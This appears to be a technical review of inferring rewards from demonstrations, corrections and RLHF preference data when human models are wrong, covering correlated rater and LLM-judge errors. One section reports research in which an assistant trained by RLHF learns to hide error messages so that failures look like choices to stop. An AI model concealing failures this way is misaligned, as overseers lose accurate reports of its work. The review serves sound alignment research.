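DoubIL, ResiduIL and DML-IL all produce a policy. An observer who wants a reward must then infer it from the policy, and small errors can grow in that step. If the observer estimates the pilot's k as 0.55 instead of 0.6, a copy of her policy strays only about 4% further from the line, but the inferred q/r drops from 0.9 to 0.67. An estimate of 0.65 raises the ratio to 1.21. A policy can therefore be accurate enough for flying but not for learning what the pilot values.

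Even knowing the policy exactly may not be enough to identify the cost function. In the pilot's problem, k determines the ratio q/r. But Zhang and Ringh show that when the state has several parts, such as position and speed, different cost functions can produce the same policy.

Hidden causes can also be a problem when IRL is applied directly to the record. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver following another car. The record leaves out how hard the front car brakes, which affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars. Standard IRL can then fail to produce a policy as good as the driver's, even when the reward is proportional to that distance.

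*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much relevant information a record might be missing. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the record omits blood pressure. Someone using ordinary IRL might conclude that B is always better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

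Benac and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward to the whole dataset. They then hold that reward fixed and look for the smallest adjustments to it for each trajectory that would make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. Their method penalises each adjustment once per trajectory rather than once per step, so one hidden cause can explain many actions.

But the method assumes that the experts acted almost optimally on what they knew. Applied to the windy flights, it would treat the drone's drift as a sensible response to something only the pilot could see. Its first step is ordinary IRL, so the shared reward would keep the bias that the wind introduced.

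## Corrections and comparisons: repeated feedback from the same person

People can also teach a machine without doing the task themselves, by pushing a robot that is going the wrong way or by watching two behaviours and saying which is better. An observer who infers rewards from this feedback usually multiplies together one probability for each push or choice. As with demonstrations, the product can mislead because one push or choice may help to predict the next.

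### Two pushes on a bag of groceries

In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) studied two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person wants the bag somewhere else, and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm in the right direction therefore deforms the bag until the person pushes the second arm the same way.

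Let ξᵢ be the trajectory that the robots would follow after the i-th correction. Earlier methods scored K corrections as

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | R) = P(ξ₁ | R) × P(ξ₂ | R) × … × P(ξ_K | R),

where each factor grows exponentially with the reward of the corrected trajectory, minus a penalty for the size of the change. Under this product, the first push is evidence that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag, because someone who minded would have done better to leave the arm alone.

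Li and colleagues give the whole sequence one score instead:

D = w^(K−1) R(ξ₁) + … + w R(ξ_(K−1)) + R(ξ_K) − c × (total effort).

When the weight w is below 1, the earlier trajectories count for less than the last, and c sets how heavily effort is penalised. The probability of the sequence is proportional to exp(D). To compare reward functions, the robot divides exp(D) by its highest possible value under each one, similar to the shortcut for the normalising constant Z of the BPD. A reward function therefore loses support only if the person could have chosen better corrections under it.

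In an illustrative example, getting away from the wet area is worth 2 units, squeezing the bag subtracts 3 units for a person who cares about it and nothing for one who doesn't, and each push subtracts half a unit for effort. An observer who compares each push with not pushing finds that the first is 4.5 times as likely from an indifferent person as from a careful one, while the second is 2.4 times as likely from a careful person. Together, the two pushes are 1.8 times as likely from an indifferent person.

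With w = 0.5, the two pushes score 0.5 for the careful person, more than one push or none would score. They score 2 for the indifferent person, who could have scored 2.5 by stopping after one. The sequence therefore favours the careful person by e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1.

Nine people tried this with real robot arms, each in five episodes. The researchers told them what to aim for, and the robot had to identify that goal from three candidate reward functions. The joint score identified the right one 82% of the time. A method that used only the final trajectory did so 53% of the time, and the product over separate corrections 31%, which is no better than guessing. The product sometimes gave the right reward a high probability at first, then lowered it as more corrections came in.

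In a browser-based simulation with 15 other people, the joint score also did best overall. The final trajectory was about as informative when people had only one robot to correct, but much less informative when they had two, because they couldn't get everything right by the end.

The two pushes are linked by what the person intends, not by a mistake. The first push is a sensible step in a plan that works, unlike the walk to the locked door without enough keys. The joint score would not help with a lasting mistake, because it assumes that people choose good sequences for their true reward, apart from noise. If someone always forgot about the second arm, the robot would conclude that the shape of the bag didn't matter.

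### A hundred choices by one rater

Developers of chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, called raters, choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to earn a high reward from that model. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

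This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. The probability of a whole dataset is again a product, with one factor for each comparison. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) points out that the standard calculation also ignores which rater made each choice.

To see why that record matters, suppose an observer wants to know whether plain or polished answers are better. The better style is worth one unit more, so a sound rater picks it 73% of the time. But one rater in five has a fixed blind spot and picks the worse style 73% of the time.

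One rater compares 100 pairs and picks the polished answer 73 times. An observer who treats the choices as independent multiplies the odds that polished answers are better by e for each polished choice and divides them by e for each plain one, which gives a factor of e⁴⁶, or about 10²⁰. But two explanations fit these choices equally well. Either polished answers are better and the rater is sound, or plain answers are better and the rater has the blind spot. Sound raters are four times as common as raters with the blind spot, so the choices should raise the odds only by a factor of 4.

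If 100 different people judge one pair each, about 64 of them will pick the better style. Each vote for polished answers multiplies the odds that the polished style is better by 0.639/0.361 ≈ 1.77, so 64 votes for and 36 against multiply them by about 8 million. All 100 choices by the single rater provide less evidence than three agreeing votes from different people.

Now suppose that the blind spot is either everyone's or no one's, with a 20% chance that everyone has it. Perhaps the polished answers contain errors that no rater is able to check. The 100 people then behave like copies of one rater:

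| Who made the 100 choices | Votes for polished | Factor if choices were independent | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 73 | 10²⁰ | 4 |
| 100 raters with separate blind spots | 64 | 10¹² | 8 million |
| 100 raters who may all share a blind spot | 73 | 10²⁰ | 4 |

With a million raters, the last figure would still be 4. Their ratings would establish which style people pick, but not whether people are right to pick it.

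Even a small shared error can matter because training a chatbot on the inferred reward amplifies it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a shift in the raters' state that raises the chance of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. The fitted reward difference rises from 0 to log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12. If training includes a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original chatbot, the best policy multiplies the odds of producing that answer rather than the other by exp(0.12 / λ), which more than triples them when λ = 0.1. The paper proposes that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort, but it does not measure this in real preference data.

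Some evidence suggests that real raters' errors lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the inconsistency in people's answers was systematic in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing those people should have changed the averages much less. The result doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, since someone with a fixed blind spot can still answer consistently.

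### Judging from an incomplete log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, worked out exactly which reward RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. In their main example, an AI assistant installs a driver and then tries to install a second program that needs it. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can run the second installation normally or with a setting that hides error messages. If it hides the messages and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

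Take stopping there as worth 0. A visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden one is worth −5 − r, because nobody knows to fix it. On seeing the ambiguous log, the rater believes with probability p that it conceals a failure, so the log is worth −p(5 + r) on average in the rater's eyes. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 5 and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a failure was hidden, the rater values a hidden failure at −2. Its true value is −10, which is worse than the −5 for an honest failure. The assistant learns to hide error messages because a success will appear in the log anyway, and a hidden failure will look like a decision to stop.

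In general, the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model but compares expected rewards, given what the log suggests. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. When each course of events always produces the same log, the reward it learns for a course of events s is

learned reward of s = Σ P(s′ | log of s) × true reward of s′,

where the sum runs over everything the rater thinks might have happened. This reward reproduces the rater's choices exactly, so a poor fit can't warn the observer, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The rater misreads every log of this kind in the same way, as does everyone else with the same beliefs.

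More suspicion doesn't always solve the problem. If p is above the threshold, stopping looks too much like a hidden failure, so the assistant learns to attempt the second installation openly, even when it is so likely to fail that stopping would serve the rater better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the assistant gives up true reward so that the rater underestimates it less. They call the opposite error deceptive inflation, in which the rater rates the assistant at least as highly as before but overestimates it more. They prove that if the policy RLHF favours is not truly the best one, it must show at least one of these errors compared with the best policy.

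An observer who knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct the distortion in the inferred reward. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so its log looks the same as one where no installation was attempted. The observer can work out the value of not trying from other, unambiguous logs. Suppose that value is 0, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the ambiguous log came from a success and values the log at 3. A successful installation must then be worth 6. In this case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

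The first example has no such solution. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the observer can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the rater's choices. The observer could give a very high value to successes with messages switched off and a low value to successes with them on, and still fit every choice. An assistant trained on that reward would again hide its errors.

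These results are mathematical, and Lang and colleagues did not test them on people, though they mention a real case in which evaluators misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the proposal to model a rater's beliefs, describing them as a list of features and how strongly each is present. It notes that nobody can yet specify those beliefs precisely.

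### Allowing for each rater's habits

If errors are specific to individual raters, recording which rater gave each judgment should help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each rater their own β as a common approach. This lets the observer discount careless raters, but β can capture a rater who reliably prefers the worse answer only if the model allows negative values.

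Raj's method deals with a milder habit, the way each person uses a rating scale. Some people score everything high, and others use only the middle of the scale. Raj models a rater's score out of 100 as

score = slope × (reward model's prediction) + offset + noise,

with a separate slope and offset for each rater. Someone who has rated only a few answers provides a poor estimate of both, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, and pulls harder when the data are thin. For 1,394 raters in a dataset called PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting new scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. On a set of harm ratings the reduction was 9.7%.

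Much of the gain comes from knowing how high a person usually scores, since part of it remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, as expected, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. The method corrects the size of reward differences but not wrong preferences.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tried to recover the right preference as well. Each rater j has a table Cⱼ, whose entries give the probability of every possible answer (A, B or a tie) for every possible true preference. The probability of all the answers about one pair is

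P(y₁, y₂, … | C) = Σₜ P(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …,

where t is the true preference and yⱼ is rater j's answer. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the true preferences and the tables, and training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

On 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, this method raised a small Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model on a set of hard questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a Qwen model trained in the same way, the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain on this test, from 6.1% to 26.1%, came with a different training method. The data in that case did not identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list instead, which makes the gain weak evidence that individual habits matter. *RE-PO* (2025) has a similar design. While the language model trains, it estimates each rater's reliability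 and the probability that each answer is correct.

The product in Huang and colleagues' formula assumes that raters err independently given the true preference. If most of them share an error, the inferred preference will contain it too, as with the taxi drivers.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow for raters who are consistently wrong. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a trust value for each rater, which can be negative:

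P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−trustₖ × (r(A) − r(B)))).

The observer can still learn from a rater with negative trust by reversing their answers. In one test, four simulated raters compared attempts at a robot sweeping task, and one consistently favoured the worse attempt. A robot trained with trust values succeeded about 85% of the time, while one trained on unweighted answers hardly ever did. In a running task with the same mix of raters, training with trust values led to a return of about 800, against at most 570 for the other methods that learned from these raters.

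Reversing the reward and every trust value together leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data aren't enough to tell which group of raters has the blind spot. Hosseini and colleagues start training with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all raters, so the inferred reward follows the majority. The method found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three sound raters and one reversed, but never with one sound rater and three reversed.

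A real rater may be reliable on cookery but misguided on medicine. A single trust value can't represent such a person, and none of the simulated raters varied by subject in this way. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that a rater who always disagrees may want something different, in which case reversing their answers would override a real preference.

### Judges that fail together

Weighting raters by their reliability works best when their errors are unrelated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) studies language models that judge other models' answers, a cheaper substitute for human raters. It proves that even a well-weighted vote can fall short of the best possible prediction when hidden factors affect several judges at once.

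In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

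The same models also compared pairs of answers, as raters do in RLHF. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, but the nine votes were still worth only two independent ones.

Two standard remedies closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. One estimates a table of errors for each judge, as Huang and colleagues do, and the other weights judges by their known accuracy. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs contained models from two different companies.

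People seem to share fewer errors than these models. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew answers at random from the pooled results instead of following individual people, so it can't show whether the same person keeps making the same mistake.

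## What tests and theorems say about using the wrong model of a person

Researchers seldom know what a real person wants, so they usually can't check an inferred reward against the true one. They can do so with simulated people, whose rewards and mistakes they choose. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated people seven kinds of bias and compared observers who knew the bias with observers who assumed Boltzmann noise.

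A simulated person without biases finds the value of each state by repeating the update

V(s) = max over actions of the average of r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′),

where γ is the discount factor. Each bias changes one part of this formula. An optimist gives good outcomes too much probability, for example, and a short-sighted person repeats the update only a few times, so distant rewards count for nothing. Each bias produces a fixed policy, so the person makes the same mistake whenever she returns to the same state.

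Chan and colleagues tested observers on 20 randomly generated tasks with 64 possible reward functions. They measured log loss, the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the observer finally gives to the true reward. An observer who learns nothing has a log loss of log 64 ≈ 4.2. Observers who wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 did far worse than those who knew the bias, and sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. An observer can do worse than learning nothing by becoming confident in a wrong reward. If it gives the true reward a probability of 0.001, for instance, its log loss is 6.9.

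### A walker who sees four steps ahead

In one example, a short-sighted person moves on a five-by-five grid with two rewards. She sees only four steps ahead, so she walks to the closer reward without considering the further one. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the closer reward can't be much smaller than the further one.

Suppose, for example, that the closer reward is three steps away and worth 1, and the further one is six steps away and worth 4. Suppose also that each walk is a single choice with β = 1 and that there is no penalty for walking. Under the Boltzmann rule, she would choose the closer reward 5% of the time, or 95% if the two values were swapped. Each walk to the closer reward therefore multiplies the odds on the swapped values by e³ ≈ 20, and ten such walks multiply them by about 10¹³.

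An observer who knows how far the person sees would expect the same walks in both cases, so the odds don't change. The observer still learns that the closer reward is worth something, because otherwise the person would have no reason to walk to it. A perfect planner would reveal less about the closer reward, because she would go to the further one whether the closer one was worth 0 or 1.

The observer doesn't need to know exactly how far ahead the demonstrator sees. Any assumption from three to five steps gives the same answer here, and the inference fails only if the observer thinks the demonstrator can see the further reward. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to infer rewards much better than with the Boltzmann model. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and a low discount factor, did less harm than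 assuming Boltzmann noise.

### Mistakes that reveal more

When the observer knew the bias exactly and had enough data, six of the seven biases could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver wants to change lanes without losing speed, and an observer has to work out which of four weights she gives to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the weight, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the log 4 ≈ 1.386 of an observer who learns nothing. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690 for three steps and 0.824 for five. These values are roughly what we would expect if two of the four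 weights led to overtaking at three steps and one did at five.

Boltzmann noise can help in the same way. A perfectly rational commuter always takes route B, whether it is worth one unit or three units more to her than route A. A commuter with β = 0.5 takes it 62% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. An observer who knows β can therefore learn the size of the difference from how often she takes B, but only if she makes a new choice every morning.

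### Demonstrators who are still learning

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates demonstrators who are beginners, so their mistakes last until they correct them. They start by valuing every action at zero, choose actions by the Boltzmann rule from their current estimates, and update those estimates after each run. The more often they have tried an action, the less each new result changes its estimate.

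The task was a similar grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the true one had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 runs, an observer who assumed the demonstrator's policy was fixed gave the true function a probability barely above 4%. The earliest runs misled the observer most, and later ones fitted better as the demonstrator approached the policy the observer expected. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced demonstrator as a learner, did about as much harm.

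To allow for learning, the observer keeps one simulated learner for each candidate reward function and does the following for each run:

1. Calculate how probable the run is under each simulated learner's current policy.
2. Multiply the probability of each candidate reward by the result.
3. Let each simulated learner learn from the run, using the rewards it would have received under its own candidate.

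This method worked fairly well even when its assumptions about how the demonstrator learns were somewhat wrong. One setting, from 0 to 1, determines how much a learner relies on the rewards that follow an action rather than on existing estimates. When the setting's true value was 0.5, the method gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

Learners can also reveal preferences that experienced people don't. Suppose two levers each produce an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either lever. A learner who pulls the left lever and gets an apple will tend to pull it again if she likes apples, and switch if she doesn't. Her choices show which fruit she likes, even though she is wrong to think the lever matters. On the grid, learners were more informative than experienced demonstrators at β = 2 and less informative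 at β = 10.

### A nearly perfect model and a wrong reward

These experiments covered particular biases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model of a person always gives a nearly correct reward. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

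In the worst case, an almost perfect model of a person can still lead to a badly wrong inference about what she wants. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes her taste, with values near 0 favouring low numbers and values near 1 favouring high ones. She follows the Boltzmann rule with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, numbers in a tiny interval around 1 are a billion times as likely as the rule implies. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, she still picks from it less than 0.1% of the time, so the Boltzmann model of her is almost perfect. But if the record consists of a single choice from that interval, an observer using the Boltzmann model infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually below 0.001.

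Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, a bias like this exists for any record and any assumed model, however small the permitted divergence. They consider such a bias unlikely in practice because it has to favour exactly the actions in the record. Persistent errors make such a match less of a coincidence, since a person's habits produce the actions in her record. However, a strong habit is a large departure from the Boltzmann rule, unlike the tiny bias in the example.

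### When the reward error stays in proportion

Under further conditions, the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The argument for this is short when data is unlimited. As before, the penalty for each action is −log of the probability the model assigned to that action. Let D be the divergence between the person's policy and the policy the model predicts for her true reward.

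- The true reward's average penalty is D above the lowest that any model could achieve.
- The inferred reward has the lowest average penalty of all the candidates, so the true reward's penalty is at most D higher.
- Suppose that moving a distance d away from the best-fitting reward raises the average penalty by at least cd²/2, for some positive constant c.

Then cd²/2 is at most D, so

d² ≤ 2D / c.

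For the commuter who values B one unit more than A, with β = 2 and an observer who considers differences from −1 to 1, c is about 0.42. If she takes B 85% of the time instead of the predicted 88%, D is about 0.004. The bound then limits the error to 0.14, and the actual error is 0.13.

If she always takes A, D is 2.13 and the bound on d² is about 10. That bound is useless because no two candidates are more than 2 apart, so d² cannot exceed 4.

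Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, that both the assumed and the actual policy have the curvature described by c, and that the error is an average over records drawn from the person's policy. Persistent errors can violate all of these assumptions. The short-sighted walker ignores the more distant reward, so even an observer with the right model of her can't determine its value. A habit unrelated to reward gives the same probabilities under every candidate reward, so it has no curvature. The curvature assumption can also fail without a habit, as in one small grid where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

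The commuter who chose once shows what can go wrong with averaging over records. Before her first choice, she follows the Boltzmann model exactly, so the divergence is zero and so is the bound on the error. But if she happens to choose A, the observer infers a difference of −1 instead of 1. The theorem would apply to a large group of such commuters, because their separate choices average out.

Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic result, with limits. The experiments used three gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, and simulated people who had false beliefs about what their actions do, were short-sighted, or were still learning. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

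They also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers used behavioural cloning to fit one policy to all ten players, treated it as the true human policy, and gave the observer models that came progressively closer to it. The reward error fell steadily as the models improved.

This is good evidence about a bias that players share, such as misjudging gravity, but weaker evidence about individual habits, because fitting one policy to everyone averages them out. The observer also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

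### Which errors leave the best choices intact

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows exactly which departures from a model are harmless. It assumes unlimited data, so the observer knows how often the person takes each action in each state.

An observer who uses the Boltzmann model still identifies the right optimal policies if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Like the bus-engine model, the Boltzmann model can reproduce any such policy, so the best action under the inferred reward is the one the person takes most often.

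Some persistent errors violate this condition and others don't. A cyclist who sometimes loses concentration and turns at random still takes the best turning more often than any other, so her lapses don't change which turning the observer thinks is best. But a cyclist who turns left at the bakery out of habit, when right is better, violates the condition at that junction.

A machine that has to weigh one loss against another needs the right ordering of all policies, including bad ones, not just the best action. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model guarantees this ordering only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though the guarantee still holds if the observer has the wrong β.

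Even random lapses can upset the ordering. Suppose the right turning is worth one unit more than the wrong one at some junctions and three units more at others, and the choice has no later effects. A cyclist with β = 2 who turns at random 20% of the time takes the right turning about 80% of the time at the first kind of junction and about 90% at the second. The log-odds of these choices are 1.42 and 2.18, so the larger difference in value looks only 1.5 times as big as the smaller one, when it is three times as big. If a machine relying on these inferred values had to get either one large choice or two small ones wrong, it would get the large one wrong and lose three units instead of two.

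A wrong β is harmless if the observer knows the policy exactly, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. This is consistent with the experiments in which Ghosal and colleagues reduced regret by estimating β, because they inferred each reward from only five pieces of feedback, too few to reveal the policy exactly.

### Slightly wrong beliefs about time and chance

Inferred rewards are more sensitive to errors in the discount factor and in the probabilities of moving between states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order). Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For the standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that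 the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

Suppose a cyclist can ride straight to the office or stop at a bakery on the way. Add 900 points to her reward for reaching the bakery, and subtract 1,000 for the next step, from the bakery to the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether they are part of her reward. With a discount factor of 0.89, they make the stop worth 900 − 890 = 10 points more. An observer who assumes 0.9 when hers is 0.89 can therefore infer a reward that badly misrepresents what she thinks of the bakery. Larger changes of the same kind can make the error arbitrarily large.

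Wrong probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose a shortcut has two possible outcomes. Adding 100 points to one and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change the shortcut's expected value if they are equally likely. But if the first has a 51% chance, the expected value rises by two points.

These results matter for persistent errors because a false belief is a mistake about the outcomes of actions. A cyclist who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed plans with different probabilities than the observer does. Someone who always gives too little weight to the future has a different discount factor.

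The theorems describe worst cases, and the misleading rewards in these examples contain large amounts that almost cancel. An observer with good reason to rule out such rewards could infer the true reward much more accurately. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, only the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad was unknown, so the inferred rewards could not contain large amounts that cancel. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, and which is more relevant depends on how much the observer knows about the form of the reward.

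Skalse and Abate also object to measuring reward error by squared distance. Doubling every reward changes that distance without changing what the person prefers. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite order. They also produce almost the same near-random behaviour, so a small error in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preference. Persistent mistakes make such errors more likely because they reduce the effective sample size.

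Even a correct model of a person leaves some ambiguity about the reward. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate show that with any of the standard models, this ambiguity does no harm if a machine uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, but may do harm in a new one.

### One reward, several policies

Skalse and Abate's theorems all assume that a person's reward determines a single stationary policy, which she follows. In an appendix to the paper on sensitivity, they discuss people whose reward allows several policies. They suggest requiring the observer's model to work for every rule such people might use to choose among those policies.

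This requirement is too strict for habits. The Boltzmann model fails it if even one cyclist who prefers the right turn might always turn left, although nearly everyone with the same reward turns right. Measuring how often the inference fails may be more useful. It fails for 12% of the commuters who prefer B and chose once.

A person who changes during an episode doesn't have a single policy. The theorems apply to her only through her average behaviour in each state, which leaves out the order of her actions and so any evidence that her lapses come in runs. The theorems also assume unlimited data, so they don't establish how long a record has to be before a temporary mistake averages out.

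### Keeping every reward that fits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling how people make mistakes. The observer instead sets an upper limit ε on how much reward each demonstrator loses, and keeps every reward function R for which

best J_R − J_R(π) ≤ ε,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward from her policy π, as in the BPD. With several demonstrators, the observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit.

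Suppose a commuter always takes A instead of B, and the observer is sure that she loses at most one unit by doing so. B can then be worth up to one unit more than A, or any amount less. Watching her repeat the trip for a year doesn't change this limit, so her habit can't make the observer falsely confident. If a second commuter shares her reward, always takes B and loses at most 0.2 units, A can be worth at most 0.2 units more than B. Together, the two limits mean that B is worth between 0.2 units less and 1 unit more than A.

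Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, and it never removes the true reward if the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues also prove that the observer can sometimes learn which rewards make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. For this to work, each badly wrong reward must be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and planned as if the others did not exist, so demonstrators kept taking the same detours. The researchers measured how far the policy that was best under the true reward fell short of the best possible result under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL,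 which tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often.

A test with a small language model gave similar results. Each of up to five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and wrote a dummy command in place of the others. With all five demonstrators, the inferred reward was higher for the correct response than for one with a single error about 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% for a reward that gives all responses the same score.

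The returned set doesn't show which reward is most likely, and it always includes useless ones, such as a reward that gives every action the same value, so that nobody can make a mistake. Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that the observer believes is much worse, such as random behaviour.

This selection rule may account for much of their success. In the theorems, the rewards for all state-action pairs add up to 1, and a policy's total is a weighted average of them, so if no single reward exceeds 0.1, no policy can lose more than 0.1. If the experiment used the same scale, the limit of 0.1 that Kim and colleagues used on the grid would keep every reward function with no value above 0.1, whatever the demonstrators did. The maximum-entropy baseline did not have the extra information about which behaviour is bad.

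The method also depends on the limits. Limits that are too low exclude the true reward, and limits high enough to allow for habits that lose a lot of reward exclude very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results. But an observer can't separate a person's reward from her errors using behaviour alone, and so needs other evidence of how much reward her mistakes lose.

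## Learning people's mistakes from tasks whose rewards are known

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate what a person wants from how she errs by looking at her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her biases and habits. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. So even an observer who knew what she would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function.

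### One habit, four explanations

Suppose an observer knows the cyclist's whole policy. She takes the quickest turning at every junction except the bakery, where she turns left although right is quicker. At least four pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Best ride for her, if so |
|---|---|---|
| A short ride | The best turning, except for a habitual left at the bakery | Right at the bakery |
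| A short ride, and a left turn at the bakery | The best turning everywhere | Left at the bakery |
| Nothing in particular | A fixed list of turnings | Any route |
| A long ride | The worst turning, except for a habitual left at the bakery | The longest route |

All four predict every turn she makes, but a machine trying to help her would act differently under each.

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and show that this doesn't help. The first two rows contain one exception each, in the planner or in the reward, so they are about equally long. The fourth row is the first with two minus signs added. The third row is also short, for a more general reason:

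1. Any pair that fits the behaviour generates the policy, since the program only has to apply p to R.
2. A few more lines turn the policy into a planner that ignores the reward, paired with a reward of zero.
3. That pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give any chosen pair a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would accept has a longer description than the minimum, because the description has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. They support this with examples rather than a proof. In one, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

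Yet people regularly judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. The economists who treated every lasting cause of behaviour as a taste made this kind of assumption.

### Paying the cyclist for speed

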